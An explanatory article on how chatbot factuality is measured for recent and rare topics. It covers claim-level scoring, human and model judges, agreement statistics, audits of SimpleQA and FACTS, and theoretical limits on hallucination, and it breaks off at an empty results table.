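# Testing chatbots' factual accuracy on recent and rare topics with human and model judges

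## What a factuality test measures and who does the judging

A factuality test measures how much of what a chatbot writes about the world is correct. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The facts in their answers come either from this training or from a search tool. Training data stops at some date and contains very little on many subjects, so chatbots make more mistakes about recent events and obscure subjects than about famous people.

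Answers on those subjects are also hard to grade. A human judge, a person who gives verdicts on a chatbot's output, works slowly and often knows nothing about the topic. A model judge, a language model that does the same job, works fast but may lack the same facts as the model under test. Evaluators therefore turn to hybrid judging, any procedure where people and language models each do part of the scoring.

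### From an answer to a score

Suppose a user asks about the 1994 Harbour Cup, an invented women's football tournament. The chatbot replies that the Harbour Cup was a women's tournament in Port Ellery and that four teams played in it in May 1994. It adds that Port Ellery beat Saltmarsh 2–1 in the final, and that Ana Ruel scored both of the winners' goals and won the award for best player.

Marking that reply right or wrong as a whole would throw away most of the information in it. Even a sentence can be too large a unit. In *FActScore*, a method for scoring machine-written biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences at the time mixed supported and unsupported information. So the evaluator first splits the reply into claims, each a short statement of one fact. A judge must be able to understand each claim without the rest of the reply, so the evaluator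 has to replace pronouns with names and "last year" with a date.

The evaluator then chooses a source and collects passages or web pages from it that bear on each claim. A judge compares the claim with this evidence and gives a verdict. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used three verdicts, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". If the only evidence on the Harbour Cup is a four-line encyclopedia article, the result might look like this.

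| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 1994 Harbour Cup was a women's football tournament | Same | Supported |
| The 1994 Harbour Cup took place in Port Ellery | Same | Supported |
| Four teams played in the 1994 Harbour Cup | Same | Supported |
| The 1994 Harbour Cup took place in May | June | Refuted |
| Port Ellery beat Saltmarsh in the 1994 final | Same | Supported |
| The score in the 1994 final was 2–1 | Same | Supported |
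| Ana Ruel scored both Port Ellery goals in the 1994 final | No mention | Not enough information |
| Ana Ruel won the 1994 award for best player | No mention | Not enough information |

If five of eight claims are supported, the score is 62.5%. An evaluator who leaves out the two undecided claims would report five out of six, or 83%, from the same verdicts. Someone should also search again before accepting a verdict of "not enough information", because the first search may have missed the right page. Semnani and colleagues rechecked such claims by hand against all of Wikipedia.

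A test can avoid the splitting by asking a short question that has one right answer, such as who won the 1994 Harbour Cup. The judge then only compares the reply with a reference answer that the test's makers hold to be correct. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Google's suite of factuality tests, uses many questions of this kind. Its model judge marks a reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and for the closed-book questions it has a fourth label for when it cannot tell whether the reply matches. This method takes less work and is tidier, but the score leaves out any other mistakes the chatbot might have made about the tournament.

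### Supported and true

The verdicts in the table don't establish whether a claim is true. Suppose a match report in a local newspaper archive shows that Port Ellery won 2–0, with both goals by Ruel. The claim about the score is false, though the encyclopedia supports it, and the claim about her goals is true, though the encyclopedia doesn't support it. These two errors cancel out, so the total stays at 62.5%.

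Min and colleagues acknowledge that sources conflict, so they define their score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy and measure only whether that source supports each claim. They also found an error in Wikipedia itself. A table credited the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala with one debut director's award for *Kick* (2014), but a passage of text credited him with several and cited a news article that did not support this. A search-enabled chatbot had repeated the passage's error.

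The source used to check claims can change a score substantially. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared training methods meant to make a small language model more accurate. They checked the claims in the model's biographies first against web search results and then against each subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered scores by about twenty percentage points for every method that produced long answers and changed their ranking. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. In their main scoring, a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

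This matters most where sources are thin. Min and colleagues list as an error the claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. Two omissions like these are decent evidence that the claim is false. Four lines on the Harbour Cup that omit the scorer are hardly evidence against a claim about who scored. But a test with only two labels, supported and unsupported, counts the omissions against the chatbot in both cases.

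### Rare topics and recent topics

A head topic is a subject that many people write about or look up, and a tail topic, or rare topic, is one that few do. Researchers have not agreed on a dividing line. Semnani and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in training data. Their head articles had between 16 and 68 million views, and their tail articles had fewer than a thousand. One tail article covers the 2008 qualifying tournament for women's Olympic football in North and Central America and the Caribbean, a real counterpart of the Harbour Cup. Such counts are only a rough guide. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a fact that is rare on the general web may be basic knowledge in contract law or materials science.

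*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses learning theory to show that learning to predict the next word leads to unavoidable errors on facts without repeated support in the training data, even if that data contains no mistakes.

A recent topic is one whose facts arose or changed after the tested model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Semnani and colleagues chose the Wikipedia articles with the most edits in the first four months of 2023, which fell after the cutoffs of the models they tested. Because heavy editing picks out big news, their recent topics were far from rare. Examples include the election of the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

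Badhe and colleagues count facts from after the training cutoff as part of the long tail and call them the "New Tail". It is better to test recency and rarity separately, though, because a search tool does not help equally with both. The model has no memory of last week's election, but a search finds hundreds of reports. A search for the Harbour Cup may find one short article, or a better-known competition with a similar name. Badhe and colleagues consider retrieval, in which the system looks up documents as it answers, particularly effective for new facts, but they warn that retrieval systems may also favour documents on common topics. When a subject is both recent and rare, such as a village tournament that ended yesterday, the chatbot may have neither memory nor reports to draw on.

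A topic from early 2023 is also no longer recent for a model with a 2025 cutoff, whereas rare topics stay rare for longer. Because cutoffs also differ between models, Cheng and colleagues built their search test from rare subjects and questions that take several steps to answer, rather than from facts that emerged after the cutoff.

Evaluators must also choose whether the chatbot may search. In closed-book testing it answers from memory, and in search-enabled testing it has a search tool. Closed-book scores measure what the model retained from training, so Cheng and colleagues limited their closed-book questions to ones with answers in Wikipedia, which they assume every developer trains on. On a recent topic, a closed-book test mostly measures whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the information. Search-enabled testing is closer to how many people use chatbots, but the score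 also depends on the search engine, and Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same one. The judge can search even when the chatbot cannot, and a judge working from memory alone is a poor choice on rare topics.

### Factual precision, short answers and abstention

The 62.5% in the example is a factual precision, the share of a chatbot's claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

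Every claim has equal weight, so the claim that the Harbour Cup was a women's tournament counts as much as the claim about who won it. A chatbot can raise its score by making only claims it is likely to get right. If the reply had contained only its first claim, its precision would have been 100%.

Amatya and colleagues compared training methods and found that one of them, FAITH, left the model writing biographies about one sentence long, with 0.4 supported claims on average. That version still had the highest precision on biographies, 0.374, compared with 0.351 for the untrained model, which averaged twelve supported claims.

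Precision is usually balanced against recall, which *Beyond Precision* (2026) defines as how far an answer covers the facts that are salient and relevant to the question. Listing all those facts is laborious, so Amatya and colleagues instead divide the number of supported claims by a fixed target and cap the result at 1. They then take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either figure is low. With a target of ten, the full Harbour Cup reply has a recall of 0.5 and a combined score of 0.56. The one-claim reply has a recall of 0.1 and a combined score of 0.18. A fixed target works better for head topics, because the sources on a tail topic may not contain ten facts.

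When a chatbot abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, it makes no claims, so its precision cannot be calculated. Min and colleagues drop abstentions from the average, which gives a higher score to a chatbot that answers only when it is likely to be right. They advise evaluators to report the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score. Amatya and colleagues instead give an answer without claims a precision of zero. On a set of general factual requests, that rule put FAITH at 0.101, and leaving such answers out raised it to 0.781.

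Tests with reference answers have the opposite fault if they report plain accuracy, the share of all questions that the chatbot gets right. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this common headline figure encourages models to guess. In Cheng and colleagues' closed-book results from December 2025, OpenAI's o3 was right on 57.0% of all questions and GPT-5 on 55.7%, but GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of them and o3 on only 1.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on how much worse an evaluator considers a wrong answer than an abstention. That choice matters more on rare and recent topics, where there is more reason to abstain.

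### Measuring the judge

Judges also make mistakes, either rejecting true claims or passing false ones. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects. To measure these for a model judge, evaluators need to know which claims are true, and they usually treat human judges' verdicts as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this explicitly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming that people agree or have some rule for settling their differences.

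Take 100 claims that a person and a model have both judged.

| | Person: true | Person: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Model rejects | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model's sensitivity is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and its specificity is 28 out of 40, or 70%. Some papers replace specificity with the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, here 30%. *EAVer* (2026), which describes an automatic claim checker, calls this the "false support rate". The chatbot's factual precision is 66% by the model's verdicts and 60% by the person's.

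Agreement is how often the two judges give the same verdict, here 54 plus 28, or 82%. Part of that is luck, because two judges who both pass most claims will often coincide without looking at the evidence. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge passes a claim. By chance, both would pass a claim in 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396 of cases and both would reject it in 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136, so pₑ is 0.532. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no generally accepted threshold for acceptable agreement.

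Agreement alone can be badly misleading on head topics, where most claims are true. If a human judge marks 95 of 100 claims as true and a model judge passes all 100, the two agree 95% of the time, but the model judge's specificity and kappa are both zero. Figures from head topics also may not carry over to tail topics, where the model judge may find less evidence and have less knowledge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish measures of the judge's quality along with the chatbot's score, and describe the human-labelled sample behind those measures.

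### Four ways to divide the work

If money were no object, knowledgeable people would judge every claim. In 2023 Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each short biography, which contained some 26 to 41 claims, and for many tail topics the people who know the subject are few. Evaluators divide the work in four main ways:

- People write or check the reference answers, and a model matches each chatbot reply against them.
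- A model splits the reply into claims and people give the verdicts, as Semnani and colleagues arranged it for WikiChat.
- Models give the verdicts, and people settle the cases where the models disagree with one another or with an earlier human label.
- Models judge everything and people judge a sample, from which the evaluator estimates the model judge's sensitivity and specificity and corrects the score, as Lee and colleagues propose.

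## Audits of test sets: why recent and rare topics are left out

A chatbot's score applies only to the topics in the test, however evaluators divide the judging between humans and models. Some researchers have therefore audited the test sets, examining where the questions came from, whether the reference answers are still correct, and how the model judge handles awkward replies. An audit can show that a test contains few recent or rare topics, but finding out how well a chatbot would do on them requires asking it the missing questions.

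Badhe and colleagues conclude from their review of research on rare knowledge that widely used general tests are heavily weighted towards commonly discussed topics. Test makers often take questions from standardised exams or from trivia based on Wikipedia, so local history and niche technical specifications hardly appear. Most of the choices behind this imbalance are sensible, because they make a test cheaper to build or easier to grade.

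### Topics that people already know

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) collected chats between pairs of crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. One played a curious "apprentice" and the other a "wizard" who could read passages from Wikipedia. Each conversation started from one of 1,365 topics that crowdworkers had supplied, such as commuting, Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, all of which had Wikipedia articles. The researchers held back 58 topics from the training conversations to test chatbots on unfamiliar subjects, but these came from the same list, so they weren't necessarily rare. The wizard also saw only the first ten sentences of the topic's article and the opening paragraphs of related ones, where an encyclopedia usually puts the best-known facts.

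In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) gave the wizard a web search engine instead and called the result Wizard of the Internet. Wikipedia accounted for under 9% of the searches. The system also ran each search with the word "news" added, to encourage topical conversation.

The subjects were still familiar ones. The apprentice chose a character from several on offer, such as a tennis lover whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal, because the researchers wanted workers to pick something they liked and knew enough about to discuss. This suits lively conversation, since two strangers would soon run out of things to say about an obscure subject such as the Harbour Cup, but it is a poor way to find out what a chatbot gets wrong about such subjects.

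### BlenderBot 3's two evaluations

Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web, went through both kinds of test. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) first reused the design from Wizard of the Internet. A crowdworker played one of its characters in a chat of 15 messages, eight of them from the bot. The worker marked whether each of the bot's replies was consistent, knowledgeable, factually incorrect and engaging. The researchers collected 100 conversations per model, or roughly 800 replies. Workers marked 2.1% of the largest version's replies, or about 17, as factually incorrect.

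That figure is low partly because many replies made few factual claims, if any. Workers marked fewer than half of them as knowledgeable, and a reply like "I love tennis too" counts as much towards the total as one full of dates. Workers may also have missed plausible mistakes. In one sample conversation about Coney Island, the bot misread a Wikipedia passage on the Thunderbolt, a ride that closed in 1982 and was torn down in 2000. Someone who has never been there would have to look up the ride to notice the mistake.

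Feedback from the bot's public website has a similar weakness. Users flagged 1.1% of the largest version's messages as nonsensical or incorrect, but gave feedback of any kind on only about 7%.

In a separate test of recent topics, the researchers drew 300 names at random from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022. They asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that answered without searching, for the latest news about each. Crowdworkers chose which of the two replies was more interesting and which was more sensible. Judging whether a reply was current, specific and true took more effort, so the researchers gave that work to a small group of experts who could search the web.

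Excluding ties, the experts judged BlenderBot 3 more current than InstructGPT in 82% of comparisons, more specific in 76%, and more truthful in only 51%. InstructGPT often replied that it had heard nothing lately about the subject, and the researchers note that a model that always gave this reply would be rated truthful every time. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from search results, some of which were wrong or out of date.

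This test measured preferences rather than error rates, so it doesn't show that BlenderBot 3 made more mistakes about the news than about hobbies. It does mean that the 2.1% is very weak evidence about news. The names came from a list of major events, so even this test's recent topics were prominent ones.

### Wikipedia as both topic list and evidence

Many test makers use Wikipedia both to choose topics and to check answers. The closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite is one example. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its questions as "driven by user interest". According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, the makers also filtered for questions that are hard for simple models. Even the rare ("tail") topics in the WikiChat test all had Wikipedia articles.

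Drawing test subjects from Wikipedia means a judge always knows where to look, but it excludes any subject without an article. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,919 named subjects from real conversations between users and chatbots, and half of them had no Wikipedia page. The models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, made more errors on those subjects. An automatic checker compared the answers with web pages, so thin evidence may account for part of the gap. Still, the subjects that a Wikipedia-based test leaves out don't appear to be easier than the ones it includes.

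### Reference answers that expire

A fixed test of recent topics becomes less recent as training cutoffs move later, and its reference answers can become wrong. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a chatbot that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often reference answers were out of date in five well-known tests released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, then compared the reference answers with current answers found on the web. By July 2025, the reference answer was out of date for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions and 64% in BoolQ, with the other three tests in between. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions,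 depending on the test.

These figures are rough and cover only the time-sensitive questions in each test. When people checked a sample of the answers that the search system had retrieved, about one in ten did not match the evidence, so some of the apparent ageing is retrieval error. The BoolQ figure looks particularly odd, because even random answers to its yes-or-no questions would disagree with the reference only about half the time. Still, some reference answers are out of date, and chatbots with the most current information lose the most points as a result.

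Many test makers keep reference answers from going out of date by excluding questions whose answers could change. OpenAI applied this rule to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). For instance, a question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. Every question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with different training cutoffs up to that date could be compared fairly. These rules keep the reference answers valid for years, but they also exclude recent topics for any model with a later cutoff.

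Badhe and colleagues warn that fixed tests increasingly overlap with training data, which makes it hard to tell knowledge from memorised test questions. Google DeepMind keeps half of its 2,104 closed-book questions private. This protects against memorisation but does not make the questions more recent.

### The cost of checking a rare fact

Badhe and colleagues consider the shortage of experts on rare subjects a bottleneck for human checking. Checking answers without such experts takes a lot of work. For SimpleQA, one paid annotator wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting web page. Another answered the question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two answers matched.

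Another annotator then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions. From the mismatches, the researchers estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

Annotators also had to cite sources from at least two different websites for each question. This guards against one site's mistakes, but it excludes facts that appear on only one site. If the four-line encyclopedia article were the only page about the Harbour Cup, no question about the tournament could be included. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

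### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA contains many obscure facts. While writing a question, the annotator saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could continue only if at least one reply was wrong. This pushed annotators towards questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, went through the set at Google and kept 1,000 questions.

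| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 431 | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
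| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

The similar questions included 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded and eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India. The researchers suspect that individual annotators wrote many of these near-copies because of how the work rewarded them. Each of the 119 questions concerns an obscure fact, but they all cover the same narrow topic. A model that had memorised a table of Colombian municipalities and their founding dates could gain almost three percentage points on SimpleQA without knowing more about any other rare topic.

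Dates made up a third of the answers, so SimpleQA would understate the general knowledge of a model that was bad at dates. The balancing step addressed that. To respect publishers' wishes, the step before it removed questions whose source sites restrict AI developers. This may have left fewer questions on rare topics because, as the researchers point out, niche information may exist on only a few websites.

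Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%, because their sources conflicted. This is higher than the original estimate of 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had by then been favouring hard questions. When several questions shared a source page, for example, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, if there was one. A question with a wrong reference answer is very likely to pass that filter, because any model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

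Choosing questions that models failed also sets the level of the scores. After the audit removed faulty questions and loosened the marking of numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4. The last step in the table brought it back down to 55.6, close to its 55.1 on the original set. The researchers deliberately lowered the scores to leave later models room for improvement. The filter may also be unfair to the models whose failures were used to choose the questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one.

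A bigger weakness for rare topics is that the test uses difficulty as a substitute for rarity. The researchers balanced the questions by topic and type of answer, but not by how much people have written about each subject. A model may fail because the subject is obscure, or because the question requires an exact figure about something famous. The score therefore can't show how accuracy falls as topics become rarer. A test would need groups of questions at known levels of popularity to show that.

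The facts in SimpleQA Verified are also rare only in the sense that models tend not to remember them, though they can easily be looked up. With search tools, models answered nearly every question correctly, and the researchers recommend the test for closed-book use only. Testing a search-enabled chatbot on rare topics requires facts that are also hard to find.

### Checking the model judge

Both versions of SimpleQA rely on a model judge. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its verdicts, 100 for each label, and disagreed with only two. The judge did less well when it marked the answers of the annotator who rechecked 1,000 questions. It rejected 56 of the answers, but 15 of those were right, so more than a quarter of its rejections were mistakes. If all 944 answers it passed were correct, its sensitivity was still 98.4% (944 out of 959). When nearly all the answers are right, even a few errors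 by the judge make up a large share of the apparent failures.

Haas and colleagues used a different method to find the judge's weak spots. They had the original judge grade replies from several models, ten times each, at a setting that makes its output more random. Then they read the replies whose verdicts varied most. This form of hybrid judging takes little human time because people review only the replies that the model judge grades inconsistently.

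Some of the unstable verdicts were on correct replies that included extra information. For example, one reply named the right governor of Assam for a period in 1949 and added that he stayed in office until 1950. Other unstable verdicts were on approximate numbers, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference answer was 200. The judge was also inconsistent on replies that avoided the question without quite declining to answer, or that said the information was hard to find.

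The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions accordingly. The judge now ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by naming every possibility. The instructions also include more examples of how models decline to answer.

Numerical reference answers now include an acceptable range. Small counts must be exact, medium-sized figures may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. A reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers used to fail against a reference answer of 8,282 and now passes. Some of the ranges are generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but its range allows answers that are off by more than 100,000. The ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about two points.

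However, regrading finds only unstable verdicts. If a judge makes the same mistake ten times in a row, its verdict looks reliable and nobody reads the reply. Evaluators still need people to read a random sample of verdicts, including those that stayed the same every time.

### Averages and what users ask about

An overall score can hide poor results on rare topics, even when a test includes good questions about them. For example, on a test with 900 questions on common topics and 100 on rare ones, a chatbot that got 95% of the common questions and 40% of the rare ones right would score 89.5% overall. Raising its accuracy on the rare questions to 60% would add only two points. Badhe and colleagues give a medical example, in which high overall accuracy on scans hides a model's consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. They add that leaderboards rarely publish results for separate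 groups of questions. The headline FACTS score is an average over four tests, only one of which consists of closed-book questions.

Test makers could reply that such totals are fair because most people ask about popular topics. Chatbots have become a common source of facts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports on research by OpenAI and Harvard into about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, seeking information made up 24% of ChatGPT use, up from 14% a year earlier.

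Users also receive facts they did not ask for. *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and estimated that between 18% and 51% of them contained factual statements that needed checking. The range is wide because different methods of identifying these statements gave very different results.

None of these figures separates common topics from rare ones. The list of subjects that Zhao and colleagues collected comes closer, but it doesn't show how often users mention each one, so a name that came up in thousands of conversations would count the same as one that came up once. The reply may well be right about most questions, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

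Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a large number of questions. Search Engine Journal puts the total at roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. If a quarter of those seek information, and one in a hundred of that quarter concerns a tail topic, that makes about six million messages a day. The people who send them often can't easily spot a mistake because, as Badhe and colleagues observe, they turn to the chatbot for knowledge they lack. If test makers published separate scores for head and tail topics, readers could weight them by the mix of questions they expect.

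## Question sets with known answers: accuracy on rare and recent facts

Evaluators can measure how accuracy falls with rarity by asking the same kinds of question about famous and obscure subjects. They can also ask about facts that changed on a known date to measure the effect of recency.

### Accuracy and popularity in 2023

Two question sets from 2023 grouped subjects by popularity. In one of them, PopQA, Alex Mallen and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. The models of the time got fewer answers right on subjects with fewer page views, and larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on popular subjects.

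Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. They measured popularity by votes or views where they had such counts, and otherwise by how many facts or works a database listed for the subject. They ranked the subjects of each type from most to least popular and divided the list into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. Among film titles, the head has 767 entries, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million.

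All three groups got the same question templates. Models were prompted to answer briefly and to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT judged the replies, and its verdicts matched a human check on 98% of 840 answers.

| Model and subjects | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
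| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 14% |

Both models' accuracy fell by more than half from head to tail. GPT-4 abstained far more often on the tail, so it gave wrong answers less often there. Meta's Llama 2 abstained about equally often on all three groups and gave more wrong answers on the tail.

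Popularity explained only part of the differences in accuracy. GPT-4 correctly answered 16% of the questions on head academic subjects, but 27% of those on tail subjects in the general category. On films, its accuracy fell slightly from head to torso (59% to 55%), then dropped to 11% on the tail. These models are long out of date, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

### Facts that appear only once in the training data

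Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some errors of this kind follow from learning to predict text well. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who scored in the Harbour Cup final. They assume ideal training data, in which documents are drawn independently, each document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true.

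The argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate. If a fifth of the training documents report a fact that no other training document mentions, then about a fifth of new documents will report a fact missing from the training data. A model is calibrated here if the claims it generates with a given probability appear about equally often in real text. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must therefore be claims missing from its training data. The model has no way to distinguish true claims of this kind from false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

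The full bound is:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of those documents, provided that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

Suppose a model trains on a million match reports, and 200,000 of them give a result that appears nowhere else, so the share seen once is 0.2. If each true result has 100,000 plausible false versions, the third term is 0.003, and the last term is 0.007. At least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.19, or 19%, of the results a perfectly calibrated model generates must then be wrong. If every result appeared in two or more reports, the bound would give no minimum.

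The guarantee can disappear for other reasons. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term becomes 300 ÷ 364, or 0.82, and subtracting it leaves little of the guarantee unless almost every birthday appears just once. *Innovation* (2026) points to a version of the bound with weaker assumptions about unseen facts, but whose error term grows with the number of documents, so it guarantees nothing when the training set is large enough.

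Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found another route to the result, which also covers questions put to the model and replies of "I don't know". They imagine a sorting task with a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. In the simplest case, without questions:

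error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

So a model that sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly must generate errors about 20% of the time, if the other terms are small. For birthdays the ratio is under 1%, so this version still gives a useful minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

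Developers then train models further before releasing them as chatbots, which can reduce errors but worsen calibration. Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. They also find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Yet models have invented references to academic papers, even though most real papers are listed on many pages. Limited capacity to store facts is one possible cause.

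The theory gives evaluators a reason to measure a fact's rarity by how often it appears in training data, rather than by how famous its subject is. Recent facts can also be rare by this measure, because a paper published the day before data collection ended may appear only once. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders need a substitute for the count.

### Rare facts with more than one answer

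ElephantBench, a closed-book test from August 2026, uses a public collection of web pages as that substitute. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, started with pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data. One language model looked for pairs of pages that contradicted each other on the same point, and another wrote questions about 4,127 of these conflicts. A third model then searched the web for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the results. After this process, 1,094 of the 8,254 candidate questions remained.

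One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which sources give as 26 or 27 August 1910. Models were instructed to list every value they recalled if sources disagreed, and to say when they did not know. A reply is complete if it includes all the reference answers and partial if it includes only some. It fails if it includes none or adds a wrong one.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
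|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged the replies, including its own. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 90% to 93% of the replies the humans checked from four leading models, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88.

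The pages are obscure, but many of the subjects are well known, including Marilyn Monroe, Frederick Douglass and Mother Teresa, so a failure rate of about 2% does not mean that the best models know 98% of rare facts. Abstentions count as failures here, so the table doesn't show how many failures were wrong answers.

A complete reply on ElephantBench isn't always more accurate than a partial one. For the first parliamentary vote on New Zealand's marriage bill, the reference answers are 78 and 80 votes in favour, because early reports gave a tally that later needed correcting. A chatbot that gives only the correct figure gets a partial mark. The benchmark is therefore better at measuring how much of the record a model can reproduce than how often it misleads users.

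Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in the public collection supported each answer. Models gave complete replies about 15 percentage points more often when the less common answer had one standard deviation more support, measured on a logarithmic scale. The same increase in support for the more common answer was associated with a failure rate 10 percentage points lower. These results fit the theory's emphasis on repetition, but they are correlations, and the models' training data may differ from the public collection.

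### Closed-book and search scores in the FACTS suite

For the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues picked the least common topics among questions that interested many users. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using search, and Wikipedia had to support each one. Five open-weight models answered the questions without search. Only the questions that all five got wrong went to human annotators, three per question. The final set includes questions about the boiling point of triphosgene and the name of the harmonica player on the theme from *The Rockford Files*.

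Like SimpleQA Verified, this set mixes rarity with difficulty. Unusually, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers, judges the replies and is also one of the models tested. The researchers checked the judging against a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same.

The search part has 1,884 different questions. People wrote 328 of them, and the rest were generated automatically from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. One question asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

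| Model, December 2025 | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Abstained | With search: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
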